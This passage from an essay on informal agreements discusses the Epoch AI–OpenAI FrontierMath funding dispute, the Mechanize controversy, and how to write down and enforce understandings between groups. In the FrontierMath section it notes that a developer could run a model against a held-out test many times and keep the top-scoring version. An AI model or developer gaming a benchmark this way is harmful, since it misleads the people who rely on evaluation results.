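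### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, announced it in November 2024 after recruiting dozens of mathematicians to write the problems. Many people thought no AI company would see the problems. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25 percent, and Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had supported the project. In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong that the contributors had not known about OpenAI's support.

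Each party described the arrangement differently. The contributors had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and some took this to mean that AI companies would not have access to them. Others would have refused the work if they had known who was paying.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see all their solutions except 50 that Epoch was still preparing to hold back. The contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI publicly without permission, which Epoch requested before the November announcement and received shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract had always allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but Epoch admitted that it had not done so systematically.

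Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologized and said there was "a verbal agreement that these materials will not be used in model training". Epoch's later statement does not mention this agreement. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3, and had downloaded the problems long after it froze the training data. The Effective Altruism Forum user bruce collected these statements.

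None of this shows that OpenAI broke its word, but the terms were weak. Epoch needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, but it had only an oral promise about what OpenAI would do with them. The word "training" was also too narrow, because a developer that never trains on a test can still run it on many versions of a model and keep the version that scores best. McAleese denied doing anything like this with o1 and o3, but neither side's account makes clear whether the oral agreement forbade it for later models.

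A written promise would have been better, though one contributor said it would not have reassured him much because nobody could check whether it was kept. Holding back 50 solutions was a stronger remedy, since it let Epoch test OpenAI's models without relying on OpenAI's restraint. Epoch also promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they started. By January 2026, Our World in Data stated in the notes it published with Epoch's benchmark data that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had exclusive access to part of it.

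### The Mechanize dispute

In April 2025 Besiroglu and two other Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced Mechanize, a company that would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to "enable the full automation of the economy". Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Besiroglu, "You are a traitor" (Dyos 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*).

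Critics said the founders had built their knowledge and reputations with money donated to make AI safer, and would now use both to speed AI up. Some also worried that people would stop talking freely to forecasting organizations if staff could turn what they learned into a business.

Matthew Barnett answered that he had never diverted money meant for slowing AI down, that Mechanize had separate funding, and that it did not plan to make meaningful use of tools from his earlier jobs. As far as he knew, the grant that supported him had no condition about slowing AI. He thought it absurd that a past funder's views should bind him indefinitely. Jaime Sevilla, who stayed on as Epoch's director, said that he had become more skeptical of AI risk as he learned more and had tried to be open about it.

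Some replies were more careful than the accusation of "traitor". One forum commenter thought that people can have obligations that don't appear in a grant agreement. He argued that a lawyer who builds her skills and reputation at an environmental charity and then goes straight to a logging company does something shabby, even if she signed nothing. But he favored a time limit on such obligations, like those governments impose on departing officials, and said he would probably clear Matthew Barnett of wrongdoing. Another commenter asked whether people who left OpenAI over safety should also use their experience only in ways OpenAI would approve. That question is hard for the critics to answer, because a rule against using what you learned in ways a former employer opposes would also silence those former OpenAI employees, whom the critics admire.

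On the public evidence, nobody broke a promise. Under Scanlon's principle, the founders would owe something to funders or colleagues if they had deliberately led them to expect that they would never do such work, and no one has shown that they did. One of them, Matthew Barnett, had openly argued against the usual case for AI risk. But people who had shared information with Epoch because they assumed everyone there wanted slower progress were entitled to be more careful afterward.

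The two disputes also give a rough test of the argument for higher standards. Epoch's largest listed supporter, Coefficient Giving, gave it $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's donations page, although we would expect Epoch to suffer for its mistakes if reputation worked in the ordinary way. People discussing FrontierMath wanted other organizations to declare any secret agreements, and people discussing Mechanize suggested that forecasting groups vet the views of new staff more closely. Those burdens would fall largely on people who had done nothing wrong, as Schubert and colleagues would expect. This evidence is thin, since forum comments may not change what anyone does and a funder may value the research.

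### Writing down an informal understanding

In both disputes, some people seem to have counted on things that nobody had clearly promised them. This can happen without dishonesty. If an understanding leaves four questions open, and two honest people have an independent 80 percent chance of agreeing on each, they will agree on all four only about 41 percent of the time.

Cedar and Dogwood can avoid most of this by exchanging a short email on the day they talk. It should do four things.

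1. **Say what was agreed.** One side writes a summary and the other confirms or corrects it. The summary should name the uses that are allowed, since "confidential" and "not for training" both left room for misunderstanding. It helps to say what nobody has promised, for example that Dogwood may still campaign for the bill with its own evidence.

2. **Name who may be told.** Cedar should ask whose decisions would change if they knew of the agreement. If the mathematicians would have refused to write problems for OpenAI, they needed to know before they started. A group that cannot get permission to tell such people should turn down the deal.

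3. **Set an end date.** Dogwood could keep the finding quiet until Cedar publishes or for three months, whichever comes first. An employer could ask departing staff not to use other groups' unpublished work for a year. Few people would find that absurd, and someone who does can say so before joining.

4. **Say how to withdraw.** The email should give a notice period and settle what happens to material already shared. Grants need this too. Epoch was raising money in February 2023 to cover its work until September 2025, and a forum commenter asked whether an organization whose views change in the meantime should offer back what it has not spent. A funder that cares about this can write it into the grant.

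Some people will find such emails cold, and small arrangements like lunch don't need them. They are worth the five minutes when one side will rely on the understanding or when a third person's work depends on it.

### When a partner does not keep its word

Suppose Dogwood publishes Cedar's finding anyway. Cedar has also promised to keep Dogwood's list of donors secret. Does it still have to?

Gauthier's constrained maximizer keeps agreements only with people she expects to keep theirs, so his rule gives Cedar no reason to protect the list. Tomasik would also have Cedar stop helping Dogwood until it cooperates again, though he advises against hiding one's own defection. Schubert and colleagues think it can be right to withdraw friendliness and cooperation from someone who behaves badly, preferably while saying why. But they would still act with honesty and integrity, because other people take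 these as signs of how one behaves in general.

Their position is better for Cedar as long as others are watching. Suppose publishing the list would be worth 2 points to Cedar as a deterrent. Ten other groups confide in Cedar, and each group's trust is worth 1 point. If each has a 30 percent chance of hearing only that Cedar published a confidential list, Cedar would lose 3 points of trust on average by retaliating. It could refuse to show Dogwood any more drafts without losing that trust, because it never promised to keep showing them.

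If nobody could ever learn who published the list, the value of a reputation for reliability would give Cedar no reason to hold back. The donors would still have a claim, because they broke no promise. Humanitarian treaties protect people in the same position even after one side breaches them.

Gauthier's rule is the better guide for future dealings, because partners like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator exploit unconditional help. Cedar should therefore make only a few commitments unconditional, such as telling the truth and keeping existing confidences. It can make its help depend on Dogwood's conduct and say so in advance.

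Cedar should also ask Dogwood what happened before it treats the publication as a breach, since someone there may have thought the three months were over. A warning may be enough for a mistake, but if Dogwood published deliberately, Cedar can stop sharing and say what would lead it to start again. If Cedar then warns other groups, it should quote the promise and describe what Dogwood did, so they can judge for themselves. If the two never wrote the promise down, Cedar should say so and report Dogwood's version alongside its own.
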